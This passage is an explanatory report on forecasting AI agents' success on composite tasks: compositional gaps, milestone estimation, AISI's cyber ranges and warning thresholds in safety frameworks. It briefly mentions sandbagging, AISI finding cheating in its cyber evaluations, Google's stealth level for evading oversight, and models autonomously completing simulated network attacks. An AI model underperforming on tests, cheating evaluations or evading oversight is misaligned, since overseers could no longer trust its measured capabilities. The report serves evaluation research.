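Llama 3.3 70B's results show why dependence between the parts can't explain such a gap. It solved 169 of the 180 commonsense questions (93.9%) and 173 of the 180 arithmetic questions (96.1%). By the lower bound for two parts, it must have solved both on at least 162 items (90.0%), and it solved exactly that many. But it solved only 132 of the combined questions (73.3%), so on at least 30 items it solved each part alone and failed the two together. Its combined score is 16.9 points below the product baseline and 16.7 points below the share of items where it solved both parts separately.

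Some of the shortfall comes from extra text. The commonsense question leaves out the numbers that appear in the combined question, so Alazraki and colleagues added them to test whether they were distracting. Llama 3.3 70B's score on the commonsense question fell only from 93.9% to 91.7%, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 81.1% to 62.8%. Using the lower score cuts the smaller model's product baseline from 68% to 53%. Its accuracy on the combined question was 33%, so distraction may account for about 15 points of its 35-point shortfall, compared with about 2 of 17 for the larger model.

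When both steps were of the same type, the gap nearly disappeared. Across 16 of the models, the average gap was under one point on MultiArith, a set of two-step arithmetic problems, although near-perfect scores left little room for a gap. On Bamboogle, which was harder, the models solved both steps separately on 53% of questions and answered 52% of the combined questions. On AgentCoMa, the figures were 80% and 51%. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that questions mixing commonsense and arithmetic are rare in training data. The combined questions scored lower than either part on a statistical test of how familiar a text is to a model.

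People showed no such loss. Non-experts answered 84.4% of the commonsense questions, 89.4% of the arithmetic questions and 82.8% of the combined ones correctly. Both parts were answered correctly on 78.9% of items. Different people answered the parts and the combination of any one item, so these figures can't show how much accuracy an individual loses by combining the steps.

### Failures that remain when the steps are supplied

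A model may fail a combined task because it never works out which steps to take, and tests of the steps alone can't detect this. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tried to separate this problem from others with a method called OracleLadder. A stronger model first divided each maths problem into milestones. The tested model then attempted the full problem with three levels of help:

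- no help
- a roadmap that lists the milestones
- the roadmap and the correct answer to every milestone

It made eight attempts at each level, and also eight attempts at each milestone on its own.

Qwen3-8B had failed 38 problems from the AIME mathematics competition unaided. With the correct roadmap alone, it solved 45% of them at least once in eight attempts. With a roadmap from a different problem or a generic instruction to divide the problem into steps, it solved 13%. This suggests that choosing the steps was a separate ability that some models lacked, and that a forecast based only on step scores would leave it out.

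The composition category contains problems on which the model solved every tested milestone at least once but failed the full problem at all three levels of help. It covered 33–48% of the 354 problems in the main set, depending on the model, and was the largest of the five failure categories for all six models. An automatic review flagged 22–29% of these cases as grading errors, such as a correct answer in a format the grading software could not read. Removing them reduced the category to 24–37% of problems.

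Wang and colleagues chose the problems by testing an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and keeping those it failed in all eight attempts although it had solved each tested milestone at least once. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often models fail typical maths problems. The result also depends heavily on the source of the problems. Screening for direct failures with Qwen3-8B selected 7% of one general maths set and 63% of the AIME problems.

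The composition category also mixes several causes. A model needs only one success in eight attempts to pass a milestone, so it can pass without being reliable. The test leaves out the final step, because that step's answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model that cannot do that step will land in the composition category even if it has no difficulty combining the others. Some roadmaps also left out a step the solution needed.

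Wang and colleagues looked more closely at 18 problems that they had judged to be genuine composition failures for one model. Another 8-billion-parameter model solved 16 of them at least once when given the roadmap and milestone answers, so most were not beyond models of that size. They also found incorrect reference answers in 5 of the 18. In one much clearer case, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts but failed the full problem eight times even when given both answers. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help.

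### Writing down the intermediate result

The size of the gap can also depend on whether a model writes down one result before starting the next step. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this in an extreme setting. It teaches small language models separate operations by training soft prompts, which are short blocks of numbers placed before the model's input, without changing the model itself. One block shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

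When the model received both blocks and had to give the final result in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6% across seven combinations of task and model. When it applied the first block, wrote out the result and applied the second block in another call, accuracy was 88.2–100%. The 88.2% figure includes one skill that had failed to train properly, and rises to 98.1% without that training run.

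So the models could perform the operations in sequence but not together, although the two-call version also gave them more computation. Ordinary agents are probably more like the two-call version. They receive most skills as text, can write out intermediate results, and use much larger models than the ones tested, which had at most 7 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced the soft prompts with written instructions and examples, the 7-billion-parameter model came within 10 points of its two-call accuracy on 16 of 18 pairs of edits to different fields of a record. The 7.6% figure is therefore not a useful estimate of how often an agent will fail to combine two skills.

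Larger models also have trouble combining facts without written reasoning, and the way they learned the facts seems to matter. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real.

Some newer models do better with facts they already know. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-step questions right and 34% of three-step questions. An evaluator should not use gaps measured without written reasoning to forecast how a model will perform with it, or vice versa.

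### Gaps in frontier models

Frontier models still lose accuracy on some combinations. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He et al., 2026) used a program to combine existing coding problems, including real bugs that affect the same files. It tested two frontier models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.6-Sol fixed every bug when given them one at a time, but succeeded on 86.5% of tasks with two bugs and 78.6% of tasks with three.

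Their other tasks were proving that connected functions work correctly, finding how a program's running time grows, and deciding whether two programs do the same thing. The table gives results for three combined parts. The baseline is the cube of the success rate on one part, and the last column divides measured success by that baseline.

| Task and model | One part | Product baseline, three parts | Measured, three parts | Measured ÷ baseline |
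|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 0.79 |
| Bug repair, Kimi-K3 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 43.5% | 0.79 |
| Bug repair, GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0% | 100.0% | 78.6% | 0.79 |
| Proofs, Kimi-K3 | 87.9% | 67.9% | 57.9% | 0.85 |
| Proofs, GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% | 83.1% | 35.0% | 0.42 |
| Running time, Kimi-K3 | 63.8% | 26.0% | 48.8% | 1.88 |
| Running time, GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8% | 32.6% | 57.5% | 1.77 |
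| Equivalence, Kimi-K3 | 95.3% | 86.6% | 90.5% | 1.05 |
| Equivalence, GPT-5.6-Sol | 98.8% | 96.4% | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that independent failures explain the weak model's decline in bug repair but not the strong models' decline. That seems right when the decline is measured in percentage points, since Qwen3.5-9B is less than 2 points below its baseline and GPT-5.6-Sol is more than 21 below. But Qwen3.5-9B's baseline is only 8.2%, so it couldn't have fallen by 21 points. As a proportion of the baseline, all three models lost the same amount, 21%. Qwen3.5-9B solved about 11 of the 168 three-bug tasks, compared with about 14 expected from its baseline, so its results fit either no interaction or the same proportional loss as the other models.

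Some of the bug-repair loss may come from having to sort the test failures by bug, rather than from interference between repairs. The agent received the failing tests for all the bugs together, without being told how many bugs there were, and had to work out which failures belonged to which bug. The single-bug tests didn't measure this step. The proofs also had an extra requirement, because the proof of each function had to support the functions that used its result.

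In the running-time task, both frontier models did much better than the product baseline, which assumes that a model must get every part right. That assumption doesn't suit this task, because the model chooses one of seven labels for the whole program and can choose the right one after misjudging a part. The models beat the baseline for this reason, not because combining the parts helped them. In the equivalence task, the model chooses between two answers, so guessing is right about 50% of the time.

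Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found that parts of a task can interfere with each other even when they are unrelated. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts, then put several in one prompt. They measured single-question accuracy with fresh attempts, so that lucky answers during selection would not exaggerate any drop in accuracy. With ten difficult science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5's per-question accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points.

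Models wrote less reasoning for each question as the number of questions rose. In open models, where Li and colleagues could measure the reasoning in detail, its length followed the approximate rule

reasoning per question with k questions ÷ reasoning for one question alone ≈ k^m

with a median m of −0.54. At that value, a question in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning that it would get alone. Questions that needed long reasoning lost the most accuracy. On two sets of questions that needed little reasoning, the models showed no such loss.

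This loss is partly an elicitation problem, since evaluators could avoid it by giving each question its own prompt. An agent's steps often depend on each other, so they can't always be separated this way. Li and colleagues tested only independent questions of the same type, so their results don't show how much of the loss in longer tasks comes from shortened reasoning.

### Forecasting with a measured gap

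A forecaster who has tested a model on pairs can try to predict its success on three or more parts. One simple method assumes that each added part multiplies success by the same ratio. If C₁ and C₂ are the success rates with one and two parts, the ratio is C₂/C₁, and the forecast for n parts is

Cₙ = C₁ × (C₂/C₁)^(n−1)

GPT-5.6-Sol repaired 100% of single bugs and 86.5% of pairs, so the forecast for three bugs is 0.865², or 74.8%. The measured rate was 78.6%.

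For the two frontier models on the four tasks in the table, this method's predictions of the three-part results are off by 6.6 points on average. The average error is 11.7 points if we assume that models succeed as often with three parts as with two, and 18.7 points for the product baseline. These averages cover only eight cases, and the method's largest error, on GPT-5.6-Sol's proofs, is almost 16 points. The method also becomes unreliable when it predicts results for many more parts. For ten combined equivalence problems, it predicts 44% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 46% for Kimi-K3, but they scored 72% and 73%.

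With more data, a forecaster can fit a curve to results from tasks with different numbers of parts. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) does this for prompts that contain several instructions. One version uses logistic regression to convert the number of instructions into a probability of following them all. Researchers can fit it to short lists of instructions and then use it to predict success on longer ones. Another version also takes into account which instructions are in the prompt, because some are harder than others.

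Both methods require tests of at least some combinations, so they do not predict performance on composite tasks from tests of the component skills alone. They can still greatly reduce the amount of testing. Twenty skills form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three, and an evaluator who could rely on results from pairs would not have to test all the larger groups.

How well measured combinations predict new ones depends on what changes between them. Li and colleagues compared how much accuracy fell on individual questions in groups of different sizes. For the same model, the losses at different group sizes had a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for measurement noise. An evaluator could therefore identify the questions on which accuracy falls in small groups and expect it to fall on mostly the same ones in larger groups.

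Skills that combine well with the partners they were trained with can fail with new ones. In the soft-prompt study, the researchers retrained skills alongside other learned skills until median accuracy on the combinations reached 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. They then replaced the partner skills with newly trained versions of the same operations. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but accuracy on the combinations fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The models had mostly learned to combine particular blocks of numbers, not the operations those blocks performed. Text instructions may transfer better, but a forecaster should still check a measured gap on some combinations that were not used to estimate it.

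### Carrying a gap over to another model

Gaps carry over less reliably between models than between group sizes. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 for the same model at different group sizes, but 0.24 for different models at the same group size. Models trained with the same recipe were more alike, with a correlation of 0.56 between Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

In the CodeWalk results, using one model's ratio to predict another model's score worked for bugs but failed for proofs. With three bugs, Kimi-K3 scored 0.79 times its product baseline. Applying that factor to GPT-5.6-Sol predicts 79%, and the measured score was 78.6%. On proofs, Kimi-K3 scored 0.85 times its baseline, which predicts 71% for GPT-5.6-Sol, but GPT-5.6-Sol scored 35%. A forecaster could not have predicted this shortfall from the single-part scores, because GPT-5.6-Sol scored higher than Kimi-K3 on single proofs.

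Training can also change the gap while the component scores stay the same or improve. *Composition Collapse* compares a model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct outcomes, with one trained to imitate such a model's reasoning. The two models had similar knowledge of the component facts, but their scores on combining those facts differed by 47 points. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar change within one model when they trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions. Its scores on separate and chained problems both improved over the first 100 steps. By step 400, its score on separate problems had improved further, but its score on chained problems had fallen.

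A change in conditions can make one part of a combined task easier and another harder. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tests audio models that must use a background sound to decide which speech to transcribe. As the speech became clearer relative to the background, two models transcribed it more accurately when transcription was the only task but less accurately in the combined task, because the background sound was harder to detect. A forecast based only on the speech score would have predicted better performance on the combined task.

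It isn't clear that gaps shrink as models improve. Hosseini and colleagues found smaller gaps in more expensive models, whereas Press and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3 did not have smaller gaps. In AgentCoMa, Llama 3.3 70B's score on the combined tasks was 81% of the share for which it solved both steps separately, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen3 models did not improve steadily with size, scoring 62% on this measure with 8 billion parameters, 68% with 14 billion and 62% with 32 billion.

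The 61 models in that comparison all predate the frontier models of 2026, so AgentCoMa can't show whether the newest models still have the gap it measured. Newer models don't always combine facts better than older ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of Redwood Research's two-step questions correctly without written reasoning, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse.

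## Splitting a long task into milestones

The product baseline relies on isolated tests, which don't show how often the agent completes each step after completing the earlier ones. The milestone method measures those rates by starting the agent partway through the real task. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) for tasks that a model almost never completes.

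A milestone is an intermediate result that marks partial progress through the task. The method works as follows.

1. Choose milestones that every successful run must reach, in a fixed order. The last one is the finished task.
2. Start the agent from the beginning many times, stop each run when it reaches or misses the first milestone, and record the share that reach it.
3. Start the agent many times from a point where the first milestone is already complete, and record the share of these attempts that reach the second.
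4. Do the same for every later milestone.
5. Multiply the shares.

For milestones M₁ to Mₙ,

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

Suppose an agent has to schedule a meeting. It finds the right email thread in 50% of runs. Starting from that thread, it picks a suitable hour in 40% of runs. Starting from a suitable hour, it creates a correct calendar event in 50% of runs. The estimate for the whole task is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

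The evaluator also has to decide what the agent sees when it starts partway through. Phuong and colleagues gave it a human-written solution to the earlier milestones. Højmark and colleagues, who tested the method, instead picked one of the agent's own successful attempts at random. They kept the full text of that attempt and the number of messages the agent had left, out of a limit of 30. This is closer to a complete run, where the agent might reach the second milestone with untidy notes and few messages left. The method also doesn't have to assume that the steps are independent, because each success rate already reflects what the agent did before.

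A human-written start is the only option when the agent has never reached the earlier milestone. But it can bias the estimate in either direction, since someone else's work may be easier or harder for the agent to continue than its own.

### Why stages help when success is rare

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so it completes 1% of full runs. An evaluator who makes 100 full runs has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the evaluator should see about ten successes at each, and the chance of seeing none at one or both is below 1 in 10,000. The two plans take roughly the same amount of agent work if each milestone is about half of the task.

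The gain shows up in the variance, which measures how much an estimate would change if the evaluator repeated the whole test. If p is the true success rate, pᵢ is the rate at milestone i and N is the number of attempts,

variance from N full runs = p(1 − p) / N

variance from N attempts per milestone ≈ (p² / N) × Σ (1/pᵢ − 1)

Højmark and colleagues prove that the second quantity is never larger than the first. In the example, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is about 1.0 percentage point with full runs and 0.4 points with milestones. The evaluator would need about 550 full runs to match the milestone estimate. Four equally hard milestones would reduce the typical error further, to about 0.3 points. Engineers use a related method, subset simulation, to estimate how often structures or machines will fail when failures are very rare.

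The proof assumes that the estimates for different milestones are independent, which is reasonable when many attempts pass each milestone. If only a few pass the first, every attempt at the second starts from one of those, and any peculiarity they share affects the whole estimate. The true uncertainty is then larger than the formula implies.

### When the agent takes another route

Multiplying the milestone rates gives the probability that the agent succeeds by the planned route. In the scheduling example, suppose that in another 8% of all runs the agent never finds the email thread but works out the right hour from a shared calendar. The true success rate is then 18%, but the milestone estimate is still 10%. More attempts at each milestone would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the 8-point error.

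An evaluator could measure the share of runs that succeed by another route and add it to the estimate. If that share were 8%, a few hundred full runs would be enough to measure it. But if it were 0.08%, the evaluator would need thousands of full runs, which the method was meant to avoid.

Højmark and colleagues measured this problem on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. In one, the agent debugs a program and then uses its output in a calculation. They chose tasks whose steps depend on one another, which favours the method. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, using GPT-4o on six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 on four.

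They graded the same full runs in two ways. The strict grading required the correct result for every milestone in the right order, while the other considered only the final answer. The upper limits in the table come from the 97.5% intervals around the milestone estimates. The last column is for expert best-of-N, a second method that Phuong and colleagues proposed.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Measured, strict grading | Measured, final answer only | Expert best-of-N |
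|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a script twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging a program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon to the Moon | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz number sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales data | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
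| Fibonacci numbers | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volumes | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The method did well under strict grading, with estimates that missed by 3.8 points on average. Only the rate for the script-editing task fell outside its interval, and this is weak evidence against the method because the measured 1% is a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were at the interval's upper limit of 0.3%, 100 runs would still produce at least one success about a quarter of the time.

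The script task shows how much the starting point can matter. Only seven of 100 attempts passed its first milestone, and all seven solutions were poor, so every attempt at the second milestone started from a poor solution. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%.

When only the final answer counted, all seven measured rates outside their intervals were above the upper limit. The Collatz rate was above it by less than one percentage point and the marathon rate by less than two, and rates measured from 100 runs can easily be off by more than that. The overall pattern is clearer, since the milestone estimate was below the measured rate on every task. The estimates averaged 44%, while the agents gave the right final answer in 58% of runs.

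Most of that 14-point shortfall comes from runs that reached the right answer without following the plan. Højmark and colleagues graded the same runs twice, so the difference between the two measured columns is the share of such runs. It averages 12 points, but was 33 points on the scavenger hunt and the freon task. Some of these agents may have found another way to the answer, and others may only have skipped a required submission or got one wrong.

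Ordinary work can probably be done in more ways than these ten tasks could. A programmer with several bugs to fix can often start with any of them, so a fixed order excludes many good solutions. Adding milestones reduces the variance but excludes even more good solutions. The method suits tasks with bottlenecks. One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, creating a Bitcoin wallet, is an example, because it's hard to imagine doing the steps in another order.

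If the starting points are representative and there are enough attempts, the milestone estimate is best read as a lower bound on the agent's success rate. A lower bound can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but not that it is safe, which is what evaluators usually hope to show when success is rare.

The experiment provides less evidence about very low success rates, because nine of the ten tasks had measured rates of at least 20%. The exception was the script task, where the agent got the final answer right in three of 100 runs, compared with an estimated rate of 0.1%. Three successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.6%, which is still twice the estimate's upper limit.

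### Letting an expert choose the next action

The milestone method gives an estimate of zero if there is even one milestone the agent never gets past. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N, which measures how much human help the agent needs to finish.

Each time the agent has to act, the model writes N possible continuations, and software sorts them from the most to the least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that would make progress, and the agent continues from there. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. If the expert picks continuation number i, the method records log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help and multiplies the estimated success rate by

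1 / (i(i + 1))

The first continuation therefore contributes a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. Over an infinite list, these factors add up to 1, so they can serve as a probability distribution over the expert's choice.

The factor can never exceed 1/2, so if the expert picks the first continuation at each of five steps, the estimated success rate falls to (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, even if the agent would have done all five steps correctly without help. Højmark and colleagues give the example of adding a trivial last step, such as printing "hello world", which halves the estimate but hardly changes the agent's real chance of success. By adding enough trivial steps to an easy task, an evaluator could give it the same number of bits as a very hard one, so no fixed formula can convert bits of help into a success rate.

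Højmark and colleagues tested the method on the same ten tasks, with 16 continuations at each step and three runs per task, and got poor results. Their estimates averaged 3%, compared with 58% for the measured success rates, and had little relation to which tasks were easy. The repeated-doubling task, in which the agent submits 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, had a measured success rate of 96% and an estimate of 0.4%. The formula gives 0.4% when the expert picks the first continuation eight times. They also left failed runs out of the average, which should have pushed the estimates up.

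A better factor would be the share of continuations that make progress. If 15 of the 16 continuations make progress at each of five steps, the estimate is (15/16)⁵, or 72%, compared with at most 3% from the original formula. When the same researchers had the expert count useful continuations, the estimates for the ten tasks averaged 41%. That is a large improvement, but the estimate for the freon task was 24%, while the measured rate was 91%.

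The count is also imperfect because the expert continues from the best option, which may make later steps easier than they would be for the agent alone. On the other hand, an agent that wastes one message can often recover in the next, so a message without progress isn't necessarily a failure. Experts also have to read 16 continuations for every action, which is a lot of work for a long task. The method is still useful for finding out whether a model can produce a rare behaviour at all, but the resulting number shouldn't be treated as the probability of that behaviour.

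### Single cyber challenges and a complete attack

AISI tests models on separate cyber skills and on simulated attacks that combine many of them. The skill tests are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They have four levels of difficulty, and AISI says even the expert level tests specific skills in isolation.

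The Last Ones, one of AISI's complete tests (called cyber ranges), simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), its 32 steps fall into nine milestones. AISI currently estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Unlike Phuong and colleagues, who started agents partway through, AISI starts each model at the beginning and uses milestones to score its progress, giving credit for the steps it completes.

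The partial scores rose well before any model finished the whole task. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached 22 steps. If only complete solutions had counted, every model over those 18 months would have scored zero.

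AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solutions, which came in April 2026. The table combines its results with later ones for GPT-5.5, from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and for a newer version of Mythos Preview, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In the range tests, models could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

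| Model | Expert-level single challenges | Average steps on The Last Ones | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | – | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | about 22 of 32 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | – | 6 of 10 |

Some of these figures vary between reports. AISI first gave 73% for Mythos Preview on the expert challenges, and its May report lists three complete solutions for GPT-5.5. Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

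Models that did better on expert challenges also got further on the range, but their challenge scores can't be used as success rates for individual steps. If Mythos Preview had succeeded at each of the 32 steps 73% of the time, its score on expert challenges, it would have finished about 0.004% of its runs. It finished 30%, which requires an average success rate of about 96% per step. Most steps in the range must therefore be much easier for the model than an expert-level challenge, and the tests of single skills don't show how many are hard.

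Average steps are closer to the final result, but they don't determine it either. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed in ten attempts, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. If a model had the same chance of success p at every step and stopped at its first failure, its average number of steps would be

p + p² + … + p³²

Opus 4.6's average of 16 implies a p of about 0.953 and a complete solution in 22% of runs, but it completed 0%. Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies a p of about 0.976 and a complete solution in 46% of runs, but it completed 30%. With only ten runs per model, chance could explain both shortfalls, though they are in the direction one would expect if a few hard steps near the end stop many runs.

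Two models with similar scores on single tasks can also perform quite differently on the range. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was about equal to Opus 4.6 on 70 single tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. A forecast based on single tasks would have been too high for both. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many single tasks.

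GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that you can't tell from the record of a run whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could no longer plan and carry on over such a long task. Starting the model at step 11, as in the milestone method, with a short, accurate summary of the earlier steps could help to show which it was. If the model then passed the step, the length of the run would be the more likely obstacle.

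The same approach would have helped with Cooling Tower, a seven-step range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the industrial part, so its failure to complete the range gave little information about the skill the range was designed to test. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

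Complete solutions need checking too. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Grading only the final result gives credit for any route to the goal, including any that exist only because of flaws in the test.

AISI's reports on The Last Ones don't mention any earlier forecast of how many runs Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 would complete. Both models exceeded AISI's trend for cyber time horizons, but AISI says the trend line is not a prediction. The results were surprising, but without an earlier forecast they can't be counted as a forecasting failure.

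### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building its next and hardest range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

Of the three models tested, all from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, GPT-6 Astra solved all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 74%, with 95% confidence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives median run times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

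The milestone method would have been hard to apply to Zero Energy. The earlier ranges contain a planned sequence of steps, but AISI deliberately designed Zero Energy without a planned route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and didn't find a complete route either. Evaluators who don't know a route can't list its milestones in advance. They could only have listed them afterwards, from successful runs, and a model that found a different route would have missed them.

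A misconfiguration made the test easier than AISI had intended by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". In effect, they started partway through the task, so their success rates cover only the rest of it. The tested versions of the models also had no safeguards against cyberattacks, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders.

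The prediction named a test, an outcome and a deadline, and it was wrong on the test as AISI ran it. But the error in the setup gave the models an easier starting position than the prediction assumed, so the test wasn't a fair trial of it. Nobody knows how the models would have done from the harder position, though AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI also said that cyber abilities had progressed faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year.

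News reports of the prediction don't give a probability or AISI's method. AISI may have used scores from single challenges, results from earlier ranges or expert judgement. The miss is evidence that AISI underestimated the pace of progress, but without knowing the method, we can't count it against any particular way of combining component scores.

In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If the inside position resembles the one that models reach on their own, dividing the success rate from outside by the success rate from inside would estimate how often models get into the network.

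## Using precursor tests as early warnings

A milestone estimate is best read as a lower bound, so it can't show that a model is safe. A precursor test is meant to do that. If ability A is necessary for ability B, a model without A also lacks B, so evaluators who can test A easily and safely may not have to test B. Having A doesn't show that a model has B, because the model may lack something else that B requires.

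A low score on skill A rules out task B only if models have no practical way to do B without A. The test must also demand no more of A than B does, or a model could fail the test and still manage B. The score must also reflect what the model can do, which requires good elicitation. Even then, a model may do worse on a test than in real use because it is being tested, which evaluators call sandbagging.

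### Setting and checking a warning threshold

Evaluators have to choose the score on the precursor test that triggers a warning and the score on the composite task above which a model counts as dangerous. A dangerous model that triggers no warning is a miss, and a model that triggers a warning but isn't dangerous is a false alarm.

The table shows eight invented models. Here 20% or more on B counts as dangerous, and 50% or more on A triggers a warning.

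| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | no | correct |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | no | correct |
| 3 | 35% | 30% | no | miss |
| 4 | 45% | 5% | no | correct |
| 5 | 55% | 10% | yes | false alarm |
| 6 | 60% | 25% | yes | correct |
| 7 | 75% | 15% | yes | false alarm |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | yes | correct |

The warning misses one of the three dangerous models and gives false alarms for two of the other five. Lowering the threshold to 30% catches all three dangerous models but adds a third false alarm. Raising it to 80% removes the false alarms but misses two dangerous models.

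Even a threshold that has missed no dangerous models is weak evidence of a low miss rate when there are so few of those models to test it on. If the true miss rate were 63%, a warning would catch three dangerous models out of three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, evaluators would need about 59 dangerous models without a single miss. Models from the same developer are too alike to count as separate cases. Evaluators most need the warning before the first dangerous model exists, when they can't yet measure the miss rate.

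False alarms are also hard to interpret because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. The apparent false alarm for model 5 may have been a correct early warning. To find out, evaluators have to check whether the developer's next model reaches 20% on B.

The warning threshold needs a buffer for progress between tests and for sampling error. Suppose evaluators think a model becomes able to do composite task B when it scores 70% on precursor test A. They test every six months, and scores on A have been rising by 15 points in that time. With 100 attempts, sampling error can move a score by about 10 points. They would then set the warning at 70 − 15 − 10, or 45%. The 70% is the hardest of these numbers to justify, since nobody has yet seen a model that can do B.

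### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on the same logic. It defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause a particular kind of severe harm. Google considers a model acceptable to develop and deploy if it is below all of these levels, because it should then lack the capabilities that the harms require. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a level, and sets "alert thresholds" to show when a model might reach one before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

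When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include updating the threshold. This is a reasonable way to deal with a false alarm, but anyone who wants to check the record of these warnings needs to know what each threshold was before the test result.

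Google also has a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth means getting around basic oversight, and situational awareness means discovering and using relevant details of the setting the model runs in. A model reaches this level if it is good enough at both that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

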